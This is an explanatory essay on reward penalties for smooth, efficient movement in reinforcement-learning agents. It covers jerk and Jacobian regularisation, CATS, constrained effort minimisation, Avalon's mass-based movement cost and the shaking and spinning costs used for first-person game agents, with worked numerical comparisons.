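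The noise also makes a penalty on jitter harder to learn from. The mean squared difference between two independent noise samples with variance $\sigma^2$ is $2\sigma^2$, so during training the policy is penalised for changing its actions even if its average action stays constant. In the racing study, the training method PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learned to avoid full reversals within 50,000 steps, while SAC (soft actor-critic), which also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, took almost 6 million.

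### What the different penalties charge for

A penalty on the size of actions discourages jitter only indirectly, and it also penalises a car for holding a steady turn. Designers who want smoothness therefore usually penalise changes in action instead. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2025) compares three versions of this penalty. The first applies to the difference between successive actions, the second to the change in that difference (an acceleration), and the third to the change in the acceleration, called *jerk*.

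Suppose the steering goes from 1 to −1, either in a single step or in ten equal steps. With a weight of 1, and with the size penalty added up over the same eleven actions in both cases, the total charges are:

| Penalty | Charge per step | Reversal in one step | Reversal over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $a_t^2$ | 11 | 4.4 |
| Change | $(a_t-a_{t-1})^2$ | 4 | 0.4 |
| Acceleration | $(a_t-2a_{t-1}+a_{t-2})^2$ | 8 | 0.08 |
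| Jerk | $(a_t-3a_{t-1}+3a_{t-2}-a_{t-3})^2$ | 24 | 0.16 |
| Racing car | 2 if $a_t a_{t-1}=-1$ | 2 | 0 |

The change penalty is 10 times as large for the sudden reversal as for the gradual one, the acceleration penalty is 100 times as large, and the jerk penalty is 150 times as large. The acceleration and jerk penalties are zero while the wheel turns at a constant rate and apply only when it starts or stops turning. If the steering alternates between 1 and −1 at every step, the change, acceleration and jerk penalties per step are 4, 16 and 64.

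These formulas measure the jerk of the action, which is the same as the jerk of the body only if the action sets a position. In many simulated bodies the action is a torque, and a smoothly changing torque can still produce a sharp movement when a foot hits the floor.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the three penalties on four standard simulated tasks, with five training runs each. They also added the last three actions to the observation, because the penalties depend on them. The jerk penalty gave the smoothest actions in all four tasks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a flat plane, it cut their measure of jerkiness from 6.8 to 1.4, but reward fell from 1,052 to 725. The change penalty reduced jerkiness to 2.8, and reward fell only to 990. On a one-legged hopper, the jerk penalty lowered reward by 30 per cent, though results varied widely between runs. On a lunar lander, reward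 rose from 204 to 230 under the jerk penalty, a difference within the spread between runs.

The researchers conclude that penalising jerk gives the best trade-off between smoothness and performance, but their comparison favours the jerk penalty. All three penalties had a weight of 0.1, and at equal weight the jerk penalty penalises jitter much more than the other two do. Independent random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds an average of $2\sigma^2$ per step to the change penalty, $6\sigma^2$ to the acceleration penalty and $20\sigma^2$ to the jerk penalty. The study also measured smoothness by jerk, which only one of the three penalties targets. It would be fairer to tune each weight until the policies were equally smooth and then compare their rewards.

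### Smoothing the policy itself

All of these terms act through the reward, so the agent has to try smoother behaviour by chance before it can learn that it scores better. A designer can instead add a term to the training objective that directly trains the network to give similar actions for similar observations.

The relevant quantity is the *Jacobian* of the policy, $J$, a table with one entry for each pair of an action and an observed number, giving how much that action changes when that number changes slightly. If the policy observes the true state $x$ plus sensor noise $\varepsilon$, its action changes over time at the rate

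$$\frac{da}{dt} = J\,\frac{dx}{dt} + J\,\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}.$$

A policy with large entries in $J$ turns small movements and small sensor errors into large changes of action. Xie and colleagues penalise the sum of the squared entries, with a weight of 10 in every experiment. They compared this with an ordinary reward penalty on action change at three weights, by measuring how much of the energy in the control signal lay above 10 cycles per second, roughly the fastest that people can control their movements. The figures are percentages, averaged over three runs:

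| Method | Walking | Backflip | Table-tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 8.8 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| Change penalty, weight 0.01 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| Change penalty, weight 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Change penalty, weight 1 | 1.5 | never learned | 0.5 |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Jacobian penalty, linear policy | 0.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

The heaviest change penalty worked well for walking and footwork but prevented the backflip. The Jacobian penalty's main advantage is that it worked on all three at a single weight. On the backflip, a change penalty of 0.1 produced smoother motion than either version of the Jacobian penalty, though learning was slower. Xie and colleagues explain that the Jacobian penalty limits how strongly the action responds to the body's state, and in a backflip the state changes so fast that even a mild response makes the action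 change rapidly.

With an ordinary network, the Jacobian penalty made each round of training about 1.5 times slower and nearly doubled the number of rounds. The linear policy in the last row avoids most of this extra training time. Its network takes only the pose the body should be in at that moment as input and returns a matrix, which multiplies the body's actual state to give the action. This matrix is the Jacobian, so the program doesn't need to calculate it separately. In this form, the method only works for imitating a recorded or planned motion.

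Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that limiting the policy's response in every direction is more than the task needs. Their method, CATS, penalises the difference between the policy's actions in successive states, so it restricts the policy only along paths the body takes. This resembles the change penalty, but it compares the policy's intended actions, before exploration noise is added, and enters the training objective directly. The penalty's weight starts at zero and rises steadily until training ends, so the policy can learn what works before it has to act smoothly.

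They also prove that the penalty pulls together the actions in two different states that can both lead to the same next state, because it pulls each action towards the action in that next state. On average, the squared difference between the two actions is at most twice the penalty. Neighbouring states often lead to the same next states, so the policy should also become less sensitive to sensor noise, and their measurements mostly support this.

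Across five tasks and two training methods, with ten runs each, CATS reduced high-frequency action by 63 per cent on average. Raising the weight during training seems to matter. On a four-legged runner trained with SAC, the policy without smoothing scored 3,656 and CATS scored 4,251. Applying the final weight from the start gave 2,572, and half that weight throughout gave 3,129.

### The least effort that still does the job

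Every method so far needs a weight. In 2019, Bohez and colleagues proposed fixing the quality of the result instead. The designer sets a floor for the task reward, and training looks for the policy that meets it with the least effort:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[\text{effort}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{task reward}] \ge \text{floor}.$$

As with other constraints, the program adjusts the weight of effort relative to reward during training, but here the weight can also differ from state to state.

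In their standard benchmarks, effort was the magnitude of the control forces and the floor was 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step. For the pole on the cart, average effort was 1.92 with task reward alone, 0.73 with the benchmark's own reward, which includes a fixed bonus for gentle control, and 0.30 with the constraint. All three policies did the task about equally well. The constrained policy used full force to swing the pole up but never afterwards. With the constraint, a simulated humanoid that only had to stand used 80 per cent less effort than with the benchmark's reward. When the humanoid had to walk, it used about a fifth less effort than with task reward alone, partly by walking more slowly, close to the floor the researchers had set.

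They also trained a simulated four-legged robot, Minitaur, to walk at 0.5 metres per second, with effort measured as the electrical power of its motors. With a fixed weight of 0.003 on power, the robot stood still. At 0.001 it walked 0.13 metres per second too fast and used 251 watts, and at 0.0001 it used 808 watts. The constrained version walked 0.05 metres per second too fast and used 143 watts. But at a target of 0.1 metres per second, a fixed weight of 0.001 came as close to the target speed as the constraint did and used less power. The designer also has to choose the floor, and with a floor of 0.9, training cuts effort even where that effort would have earned more than 0.9.

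### Catching one exploit or slowing everything

The racing penalty is very narrow. Steering that alternates between 0.99 and −0.99 has a product of −0.98 and isn't penalized. Nor is alternating between 0.5 and −0.5, which a real steering motor might also fail to follow. The policy seems not to have exploited either gap. Exploration noise may explain the first, because it would often push an intended 0.99 past 1, and the program then cuts the action back to exactly 1. The policy's only inputs are the distances to the walls, which don't include its previous steering. It can therefore avoid the penalty reliably only by steering in similar ways when those distances are similar, so the penalty may have smoothed the steering more broadly than its formula suggests.

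An earlier racing team had penalised both the size and the rate of steering, which reduced the slaloming on real cars but didn't end it. Sivashangaran and colleagues take this as support for the narrow version. The two projects differed in too many other ways to settle the question, but broad penalties clearly have a drawback. At a weight of 1, a driver who catches a skid by flicking the wheel from 0.5 to −0.5 would be penalised 1 under the change penalty, 6 under the jerk penalty and nothing under the racing penalty. The failed backflip is a more extreme form of the same problem. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, found the problem with policy smoothing too. Their method penalises differences between the policy's behaviour in a state and in nearby states, with most weight on the worst cases. On a four-legged runner rewarded for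 speed, stronger smoothing meant a lower score.

It is possible to charge for shaking more than for speed. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, use a term from an earlier method that divides the acceleration of the action by a measure of how far the action has moved over two steps:

$$\left(\frac{d_2-d_1}{\tanh(d_1+d_2)+\epsilon}\right)^2$$

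Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are two successive changes in the action, $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero, and tanh keeps the rest of the denominator between −1 and 1. If the action goes from 1 to −1 and stays there, the penalty peaks at about 4. If it goes from 1 to −1 and straight back, the net movement over the two steps is zero, so only $\epsilon$ remains in the denominator and the penalty is very large. The formula therefore penalizes a useless wobble, even a small one, far more than a quick, decisive movement.

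The case for general smoothing is strongest on real machines, because sensor noise will shake an oversensitive policy whether or not anyone has found an exploit. In Ahn and colleagues' tests, an ordinary PPO policy brought a robot's hand within 5 centimetres of its target in 88.5 per cent of attempts in simulation, but in only 2.8 per cent on the real robot. Jitter may not account for all of that drop, but CATS did reduce the oscillation on the real robot. Kobayashi and Yamanaka's smoothing likewise made a real four-legged robot walk more gently and efficiently, with no significant loss of accuracy in following speed commands. The racing penalty would do little in such cases, because noise can shake a machine badly without driving its controls from one extreme to the other.

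A better fix for the steering fault is to measure how fast the real motor turns the wheels and limit the simulated steering to that rate. The policy then can't reverse the steering instantly, even partially. It can still correct a skid as fast as the real car can, and it learns to start turning early enough to allow for the delay.

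## Avalon: a movement cost built from human body masses

The racing penalty is a flat 2 points, whatever the car weighs. A designer can also try to calculate the penalty for a movement from the mass of the moving body. Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Avalon* for a survival game that both people and trained agents play.

### One body for people and agents

Each game takes place in a newly generated 3D world, usually an island with cliffs, buildings, fruit trees and animals. The player has to reach food and eat it. The 20 tasks have the same rules and reward, and differ only in the world. In the climbing task, for example, the food is always at the top of a cliff. Sixteen tasks each require one basic skill, and the other four combine several.

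People play with a virtual reality headset and a controller in each hand. An agent controls the same body by choosing 21 values ten times per simulated second. These values move and turn the head and both hands, open or close each grip, and trigger a jump. Moving the head forwards or sideways moves the whole body, while moving it down only makes the player crouch. The agent observes a 96-by-96-pixel image with depth, the position of its hands, its remaining energy and the time left.

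Albrecht and colleagues recorded 32 people playing 1,000 worlds for about 215 hours in total, and scaled the scores so that the average person gets 1 and an agent that acts at random gets 0. After 50 million steps of training, the best of three standard methods scored 0.20. The company behind the game, Generally Intelligent (now Imbue), later added on its project page, *Avalon* (2022), that well-tuned PPO does reasonably well on the basic tasks but that most methods do poorly on the combined ones.

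### Energy terms and penalty terms

A player starts with an energy of 1, and the game ends if this falls to zero. During training, the reward at each step is

$$R = (E_{\text{food}} - E_{\text{predators}} - E_{\text{fall}}) - (P_{\text{frame}} + P_{\text{move}}).$$

The three $E$ terms are changes in the player's energy. Most food adds 1, and a banana adds 0.5. A wolf's attack removes 0.5, and a snake's removes 5, which is always fatal. The two $P$ terms reduce the reward without changing the player's energy. Albrecht and colleagues call them penalty terms and include them only to help the agent choose better actions while it learns.

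Only predators and falls drain an agent's energy in *Avalon*, so it can't starve or run itself to exhaustion. In a world without predators or falls, an agent that does nothing survives until time runs out. The agent's incentive to look for food comes from the reward for eating it and from $P_{\text{frame}}$, a penalty of 0.0001 for every frame (a tenth of a second).

The researchers describe the movement penalty as a way "to encourage efficiency and prevent erratic motion". It adds up the energy needed to speed up or raise each part of the body:

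$$P_{\text{move}} = C_{\text{move}}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{body, hands}} (\Delta K_i + \Delta P_i) + \Delta P_{\text{head}}\Big)$$

$$\Delta K_i = C_K\, m_i \max(0,\ \bar v\cdot\Delta v), \qquad \Delta P_i = C_P\, m_i\, g\, \max(0,\ \Delta h)$$

Here $m_i$ is the mass of the part, which is 60 kg for the body, 4.8 kg for the head and 3 kg for each hand. The researchers chose these values to be close to human averages. A human hand weighs only about half a kilogram, though, so the 3 kg probably stands for the whole arm. Gravity, $g$, is 10 metres per second squared, and $\Delta h$ is the height the part gained during the step. The program measures the movement of the head and hands relative to the body, so a jump doesn't add a second penalty for the hands rising with it.

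$\Delta K$ is the gain in kinetic energy, the energy of motion. It multiplies the average velocity over the step, $\bar v$, by the change in velocity, $\Delta v$. If the average is taken as the midpoint between the velocities at the start and end of the step, the product with the mass is exactly the familiar difference,

$$m\,\bar v\cdot\Delta v = \tfrac12 m\,|v_{\text{end}}|^2 - \tfrac12 m\,|v_{\text{start}}|^2.$$

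$C_K$ and $C_P$ set how much each kind of energy counts, and $C_{\text{move}}$ converts the total from joules into reward.

### Paying only on the way up

Without the $\max(0,\dots)$, the height charge would be useless against pointless movement. Suppose a hand passes through the heights $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n$. The charges then add up to

$$mg(h_1-h_0) + mg(h_2-h_1) + \dots + mg(h_n-h_{n-1}) = mg(h_n-h_0).$$

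Every height in between cancels, as in potential-based shaping, so without discounting, a hand that goes up and down all day and ends where it began would incur no net penalty. Discounting leaves a small one. With a discount factor of 0.99, raising a hand by 0.2 metres incurs a penalty of 6 joules, and lowering it half a second later earns back 5.7. The agent would also earn reward for walking downhill.

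With the $\max$, a descent counts as zero, and the total is the hand's weight times all the distance it has travelled upwards. Ten lifts of a 3 kg hand by 0.2 metres therefore cost

$$10 \times 3 \times 10 \times 0.2 = 60 \text{ joules}.$$

This is closer to how a human arm works, since lowering a weight doesn't put energy back into the muscles.

### Movements that cost nothing

In the published table of constants, $C_P$ is 1 and $C_K$ is 0. The kinetic term is therefore switched off, and only gains in height cost anything. These are the charges for a few movements, in joules, with the published constants and with a kinetic coefficient of 1:

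| Movement | As published | With $C_K = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a hand slowly by 0.2 metres | 6 | 6 |
| Swing a hand sideways to 2 metres per second, then stop | 0 | 6 |
| Reverse that hand in one step, from 2 metres per second left to 2 right | 0 | 0 |
| Start running, up to 5 metres per second | 0 | 750 |
| Spin on the spot | 0 | 0 |
| Jump half a metre | 300 | about 900 |

So the agent can shake its hands from side to side, turn its head back and forth, and run in circles on level ground without penalty, though it is penalised if a hand trembles up and down. For a real person, speeding up also takes work. An open textbook from OpenEdMB lists both accelerating to a full run and climbing stairs as work that a person does on the outside world. By the figures above, a running start takes as much energy as raising the body by 1.25 metres.

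Setting the kinetic coefficient to 1 would fix only part of this. The formula compares the speed at the start of a step with the speed at the end, so an instant reversal, the most typical form of jitter, counts as no change, although a real arm would have to brake and then accelerate again. Spinning is also unpenalized because neither equation has a term for rotation, although Albrecht and colleagues write that the penalties for the body include its rotations.

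The kinetic term would also penalize jumping too heavily. A half-metre jump takes about 300 joules of work. With $C_K = 1$, the penalty would be 300 for the speed at take-off, 300 for the height, and 300 for speeding up on the way down, where gravity does the work. The researchers don't explain why they set the coefficient to zero, but avoiding this kind of double counting would have been a decent reason.

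The formula for the head's height penalty also doesn't match its purpose. The researchers included the penalty to penalise keeping the head tilted, but it applies only when the agent raises its head, so the agent can then hold it there without further penalty.

### How strong the penalty was

The overall coefficient, $C_{\text{move}}$, is $10^{-8}$, and that makes the penalty almost invisible next to everything else in the reward:

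| Event | Effect on reward |
|---|---|
| Eat an apple | +1 |
| Wolf attack | −0.5 |
| One frame passes | −0.0001 |
| Climb a 20-metre cliff (body only) | −0.00012 |
| Jump half a metre | −0.000003 |
| Lift a hand ten times by 0.2 metres | −0.0000006 |

Climbing the cliff reduces the reward about as much as standing still for an eighth of a second. The movement penalty would match the time penalty only if the agent raised its whole body nearly 17 metres in every frame.

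A coefficient this small could be a misprint, but the paper's table of training settings repeats it for all three methods, PPO, IMPALA and Dreamer. The PyPI page for the *Avalon* code package lists no reward coefficients, so the evidence for $10^{-8}$ comes from those two tables.

Unlike the masses and heights, the conversion rate between joules and food has no physical basis. With a coefficient of $10^{-8}$, one apple offsets 100 million joules of lifting. A real apple contains roughly 400,000 joules, which would make the coefficient 250 times as large, and larger still if it included the energy that muscles lose as heat.

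The researchers tuned $C_{\text{move}}$ along with the other training settings. If they chose settings by the game score, which ignores movement, the search would have favored a larger value only if calmer agents also found more food. All three methods also give the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied, with weights between 0.00015 and 0.005. These weights and $C_{\text{move}}$ have different units, so they can't be compared directly, but the bonus probably encouraged varied movement much more strongly than the movement cost discouraged it.

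Albrecht and colleagues didn't train an agent without the movement penalty or with a larger one, so no experiment isolates the penalty's effect. They also didn't measure how smoothly any agent moved. The only component they removed for comparison was the gradual increase in difficulty during training, and without it the agents did no better than chance.

One observation in the paper suggests that the penalty did little for efficiency. Some agents opened doors by grabbing the latch and jumping, when they could have raised the hand instead. If the jump was half a metre and the latch needed a lift of 0.2 metres, the agents used about 50 times as much energy as they had to. The extra penalty was 0.000003, which the agent would recover by opening the door one frame sooner.

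Raising the coefficient could instead deter agents from climbing to reach food. If a designer multiplied it by 300, ten pointless lifts would reduce the return about as much as a two-frame delay, and a 20-metre climb would carry a penalty of 0.036, compared with a reward of 1 for an apple. But PPO used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so at ten steps per second, an apple a minute away is worth only 0.0024 when the agent decides whether to climb. If the climb takes up the first 20 seconds, its discounted penalty is about 0.016, so the best policy would be to stay at the bottom. The problem is worse early in training, when an agent has rarely found food and mostly experiences the penalty for moving.

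### Charged in training, absent from the score

When the researchers test an agent, they set $C_{\text{move}}$ to zero. The score for a game is

$$S = \max(0,\ E_{\text{end}} - E_{\text{start}} + 0.0001\,T),$$

where $T$ is the number of frames left when the game ends. The bonus for time left is the frame penalty in another form. If a game may last $N$ frames and the player finishes after $t$, the penalty in training totals $-0.0001\,t$, while the bonus is $0.0001(N-t)$, and the two differ by a constant that the player can't influence. Movement is thus the only thing that the agent pays for in training and that the score leaves out entirely.

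Albrecht and colleagues leave the movement penalty out of the test score to make the comparison with people fair. A person who waves both arms about for an hour already gets sore shoulders, so lowering their score as well would count the same effort twice. The agent learned any restraint it has before the test and does not learn during it, so removing the penalty has practically no effect on its behavior.

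The arrangement works only if training produced that restraint, which the score doesn't measure. An agent that walks calmly to an apple gets the same score as one that flails all the way there, if they arrive at the same time. Someone competing for a high score also has a reason to drop the movement penalty from training, since it can't raise the score and may lower it. To find out whether the penalty worked, a researcher has to measure movement separately, for example in joules per game, and report it next to the score.

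The missing limits may also have affected the comparison between agents and people. Agents occasionally beat the average person, and the researchers think this mostly happened in very short games, where the agent moved faster and turned towards the food more quickly. Turning on the spot is one of the movements that carried no penalty even in training. A person has to find the food by turning their head while wearing a headset, or by using the joystick, so part of the agent's advantage in those games probably came from its body.

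### What the terms assume about the agent's life

Each term in the reward describes one aspect of a 60 kg person looking for food on an island. Some terms are more accurate than others, and parts of the description are wrong even within the game.

The movement penalty counts only the mass of the player's own body. Several tasks require the player to carry logs or stack stones, but the formula has no term for the load, so the penalty for lifting a hand is the same whether it is empty or holding a stone. For a warehouse robot, whose main job is lifting other things, the penalty would leave out most of the work.

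The formula also assumes that gaining height is what tires a body. This is a fair simplification for climbing but a poor one for walking on level ground, which takes energy but counts as zero here. It would suit a drone even less, because hovering drains the battery quickly without gaining height and would also count as zero. Some electric machines recover energy as they descend, so a version for them should replace the $\max(0,\dots)$ with a term that restores part of the energy.

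The fall term is the only one of the body's physical limits that can kill the agent:

$$E_{\text{fall}} = 0.000026\; m_{\text{body}} \max(0,\ v^2 - 10^2)$$

Here $v$ is the vertical speed on hitting the ground. Albrecht and colleagues say that falls of under 12 metres do no damage and falls of over 28 metres are fatal, but their published constants imply that, in free fall under the game's gravity, damage starts at 5 metres and becomes fatal at about 37. Either way, the simulated body is unusually tough, since a real fall from 12 metres, about four storeys, would probably cause severe injuries or death.

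Because damage depends only on how fast the player hits the ground, a player can get down a cliff by dropping, grabbing the wall, and dropping again. A real climber who caught a ledge at 9 metres per second would injure a shoulder or lose their grip. The formula also gives strange results for much heavier or lighter bodies. A fall of about 8 metres would kill a 600 kg body, while a 6 kg robot would survive one of more than 300 metres, because damage grows with mass but the energy that absorbs it is always 1.

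The frame penalty encourages the agent to act quickly, but much of the pressure to do so comes from the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, delaying an apple by one frame reduces its value by 1 per cent, which is 100 times the frame penalty. At 0.998, the value IMPALA used, the ratio is 20. Acting quickly isn't always best in this game. A jaguar stops chasing a player who stands still, and a single attack reduces the reward by as much as 5,000 frames of waiting, or more than eight minutes, so the frame penalty is at least small enough that waiting can be worthwhile.

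The frame penalty encourages haste only because the game ends soon after the player has eaten everything. Albrecht and colleagues hoped to add food that grows back, along with rest and a cycle of day and night. If food grew back and the game ran for a fixed time, every surviving player would receive the same total frame penalty, however fast it moved. The penalty would no longer encourage speed and would only make dying early slightly less harmful to a player's total reward.

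## Game agents that shake and spin

*Avalon* did not penalize turning on the spot, which agents in first-person games tend to do a lot. They see only what is in front of them, so they have to turn to find things, and they can reverse a turn at their next decision. In *Towards Human-Like RL*, Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) noticed that an agent trained to collect fruit in a simple 3D game scored well but kept swinging its view from side to side or spinning in circles, which unsettled human players. They saw the same shaking in a demonstration video of an agent that plays capture-the-flag in *Quake III Arena*. They added a penalty that grows as the agent gets better at the game, on the grounds that people avoid such movements because of fatigue.

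### Earlier limits on game agents

*Video Game Agents with Human-like Behavior using the Deep Q-Network*, by Morita and Hosobe, describes and builds on work from 2013 in which Nobuto Fujii and colleagues gave an agent for the platform game *Infinite Mario Bros.* three human limits. They added random noise to the agent's observations to represent misjudgement, and delayed the observations by a few frames to represent reaction time. To represent tiredness, they gave the agent a fixed negative reward each time it changed the key it was pressing. This penalty doesn't grow with repeated key changes, and the agent's play never weakens, so the penalty discourages key changes but doesn't make the agent tired.

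Katayose (2016), in *Autonomous Generation of Human-like Behaviors of Video-Game Agents using Biological Constraints*, the project's final report, states that people found the limited agents more human than human players. In Morita and Hosobe's test, however, the human player scored highest. Ten people aged 19 to 23 rated videos of about 20 seconds on a scale from 1 (mechanical) to 7 (human-like), and the human player averaged 5.4. The three limits raised a simple learning agent from 2.3 to 4.0, and a stronger one, which uses a neural network, from 1.7 to 3.3. A fourth limit, "confusion", increases the noise and delay when many objects surround Mario. It raised the stronger agent to 4.3 but lowered the simple one to 3.6. With ten raters and one video per player, small differences mean little. The researchers also switched the original three limits on together, so the ratings don't show what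 the tiredness penalty did.

The AI company DeepMind directly limited the actions of AlphaStar, its agent that plays StarCraft II. Ho and colleagues report that before the limit, AlphaStar sometimes peaked at 900 or 1,500 actions a minute, against at most 600 for human players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a version that could make at most 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds, or 264 a minute. A monitoring layer between the agent and the game enforced the cap. DeepMind (2019) worked on the limits with a professional player, Dario Wünsch, and also made the agent view the game through a movable camera.

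Under a cap, every pointless action uses up one of the 22, so the agent has to choose the actions that matter most. In a smaller training experiment, lowering the cap made the agent much weaker. Raising it also made the agent weaker, perhaps because it then learned fine control of individual units at the expense of varied strategies. But a cap on actions doesn't make play human-like. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* explains that actions per minute don't measure how accurately a player aims the mouse, how many of the actions happen in combat, or how the player controls the camera.

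### Counting shakes and spins

Ho and colleagues' *shaking cost* covers the last eight horizontal actions, each of which is left, right or nothing. A reversal is a left followed by a right, or a right followed by a left, with only pauses in between. The cost is the number of reversals divided by seven, the most that eight actions can contain. For example, the sequence left, right, nothing, nothing, left, left, right, right has three reversals, so

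$$C_{\text{shake}} = \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.43.$$

The window moves forward one action at a time, so the same reversal can count more than once. If the second turn comes $d$ actions after the first, both fall within $8-d$ successive windows, and the reversal adds $(8-d)/7$ to the total. An immediate reversal therefore adds 1, one that takes four actions adds 4/7, and one that takes eight or more adds nothing. The fruit game runs at 50 frames per second with one decision every four frames, so eight actions last 0.64 seconds.

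A steady spin contains no reversals, so Ho and colleagues added a penalty of 1, the *spinning cost*, each time the agent completes a full turn in one direction. An agent could avoid both penalties by turning most of the way round, pausing for seven actions and turning back, but the researchers don't report any agent that did this.

The researchers add the penalties for shaking and spinning with equal weight, but shaking can incur a much larger penalty. An agent that reverses at every action incurs a penalty of 1 per action, while one that completes a circle every five actions, as in the researchers' illustration, incurs 0.2 per action.

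In the fruit game, the agent's listed input is a single image. The image doesn't show the agent's last eight actions, so the agent can't determine the penalty for its next turn from the image alone.

### A weight that follows the score

A designer who sets a limit on shaking has to know how much shaking the game requires. Ho and colleagues argue that this is usually impractical without experiments, since collecting fruit takes some. Like Bohez and colleagues before them, they set a floor on performance and minimise the cost. If $J_c$ is the expected total of the shaking and spinning costs and $J_v$ is the expected total task reward, both discounted, the problem is

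$$\min_\pi J_c \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_v \ge V_{\text{th}}.$$

The suggested floor $V_{\text{th}}$ is 80 per cent of the best value an agent reaches without the penalties, so the designer has to train an unpenalised agent first. If that agent scores 100, the floor is 80, and the method may give up as much as a fifth of the score for calmer movement.

The next step is to move the floor into the quantity that training minimises. Let $g = V_{\text{th}} - J_v$ be the shortfall, which is negative when the agent is above the floor. The *augmented Lagrangian*, a standard technique for constrained problems, is

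$$J_c + \lambda(g+y) + \frac{\mu}{2}(g+y)^2, \qquad y \ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is a price on missing the floor, and $\mu$ makes large misses disproportionately expensive. The extra variable $y$ absorbs a surplus, so that the squared term doesn't penalise an agent for beating the floor. For a given policy, the expression is smallest when $g+y = -\lambda/\mu$, or when $y=0$ if reaching that value would take a negative $y$. Substituting the best $y$ gives

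$$J_c + \frac{1}{2\mu}\left(\max\{0,\ \lambda+\mu g\}^2 - \lambda^2\right).$$

Training changes the policy in small steps, so at each step only the slope of this expression matters. Raising $J_v$ by one unit lowers it by about $m = \max\{0, \lambda + \mu g\}$, with $g$ taken from the current policy. A training step therefore minimises $J_c - mJ_v$. If $m$ is positive, dividing by it and reversing the sign turns this into maximising

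$$J_v - \frac{1}{\lambda + \mu(V_{\text{th}} - J_v^{\text{old}})}\,J_c.$$

This is an ordinary penalty whose weight is small when the agent's score is far below the floor and grows as the score rises. The program also updates $\lambda$, raising it by $\mu$ times the shortfall while the score is below the floor and lowering it while the score is above.

Ho and colleagues call this version AB-CPO. It requires the program to judge when the policy is stable enough to update $\lambda$, and the weight becomes infinite once the score exceeds the floor by $\lambda/\mu$, unless the designer caps it. Their main version, ABC-RL, replaces the weight with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

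$$\Lambda = \frac{W}{1+e^{-(V_{\text{avg}}-V_{\text{th}})/h}}$$

Here $V_{\text{avg}}$ is the average score over the last ten episodes, $W$ is the largest possible weight, and $h$ sets how gradually the weight rises. The researchers don't report their values for $W$ and $h$. To see how the formula works, suppose the floor is 80, $W$ is 1 and $h$ is 5. The Lagrangian weight that matches this curve at the floor has $\lambda = 2$ and $\mu = 0.2$. An agent with a shaking cost of 3/7 then receives these penalties per step:

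| Average score | Lagrangian weight | Sigmoid weight | Sigmoid penalty for 3/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 75 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 85 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.98 | 0.42 |

The sigmoid barely penalizes shaking early in training, which helps while the agent is still learning to find anything. But the two formulas match only near the floor, and the sigmoid has no multiplier like AB-CPO's $\lambda$, which keeps rising while the score is too low and so keeps shifting the balance towards the task. The sigmoid weight depends only on recent scores, so training can settle wherever the gain from shaking balances the penalty. The agent may still shake at a score of 95 if $W$ is small, or settle below 80 if $W$ is very large. The designer still has to choose a weight, though a bad choice does less harm early in training.

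### Collecting bananas

The fruit game is *Banana Collector*, from a toolkit by the game-engine company Unity. A yellow banana earns 1 and a blue one loses 1, and a game lasts 2,000 steps. Ho and colleagues trained four kinds of agent with PPO, with three runs of a million steps for each. They report the results as curves:

| Agent | Weight on the costs | Score | Shaking | Spinning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
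| Baseline | None | Highest | High | High |
| Fixed weight | 1 throughout | Lowest | Almost none | Close to the baseline by the end |
| AB-CPO | Lagrangian | Slightly below baseline | Low | Near zero |
| ABC-RL | Sigmoid | Slightly below baseline | Low, but above AB-CPO | Near zero |

The fixed-weight agent stopped shaking but went on spinning. The researchers attribute this to the shaking penalty dominating the total, which fits the penalties of 1 per action for shaking and 0.2 for spinning. A weight of 1 is also very heavy, since a single immediate reversal cancels out a yellow banana, and shaking at 3/7 through a whole game would cancel out 857. Because Ho and colleagues tried no other fixed weight, their experiment shows that a weight of 1 was too high from the start, but not that an adaptive weight beats a well-chosen fixed one.

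Eight people also played 80 games in total. All four agents outscored them, even the fixed-weight agent. AB-CPO shook about as much as the people did, and both adaptive agents spun almost as little as the people, who hardly spun at all. This similarity covers only shaking and spinning, and nobody watched the agents to judge whether they looked human.

### Searching for a hidden platform

The team then tried four games from DMLab-30, DeepMind's collection of first-person environments, using a different training method and about 100 million frames per run. They again ran each agent three times, and left out AB-CPO because the training method didn't keep successive policies close enough together for it. In a game of collecting good objects and a puzzle with keys and coloured doors, ABC-RL scored about as well as the baseline, with almost no shaking or spinning. In laser tag, the baseline shook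 and spun a lot at first but only slightly by the end of training, so some of this behaviour seems to be a stage that can pass without a penalty.

The fourth game is a water maze in which the agent has to find a hidden platform. Each time the agent succeeds, the game rewards it and resets its position, and from then on it should remember where to go. ABC-RL did better than the fixed weight but worse than the baseline, and its performance fluctuated.

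Ho and colleagues think the agent needed to shake and spin to find the platform. As its rewards rose, the penalty weight rose too and suppressed the searching, so the agent found the platform less often. The lower scores would then have reduced the weight until the agent learned to search again. The ten-episode average probably made the swings worse, because the weight changed only after performance had changed. They didn't test this explanation, for example by holding the weight constant once performance was good.

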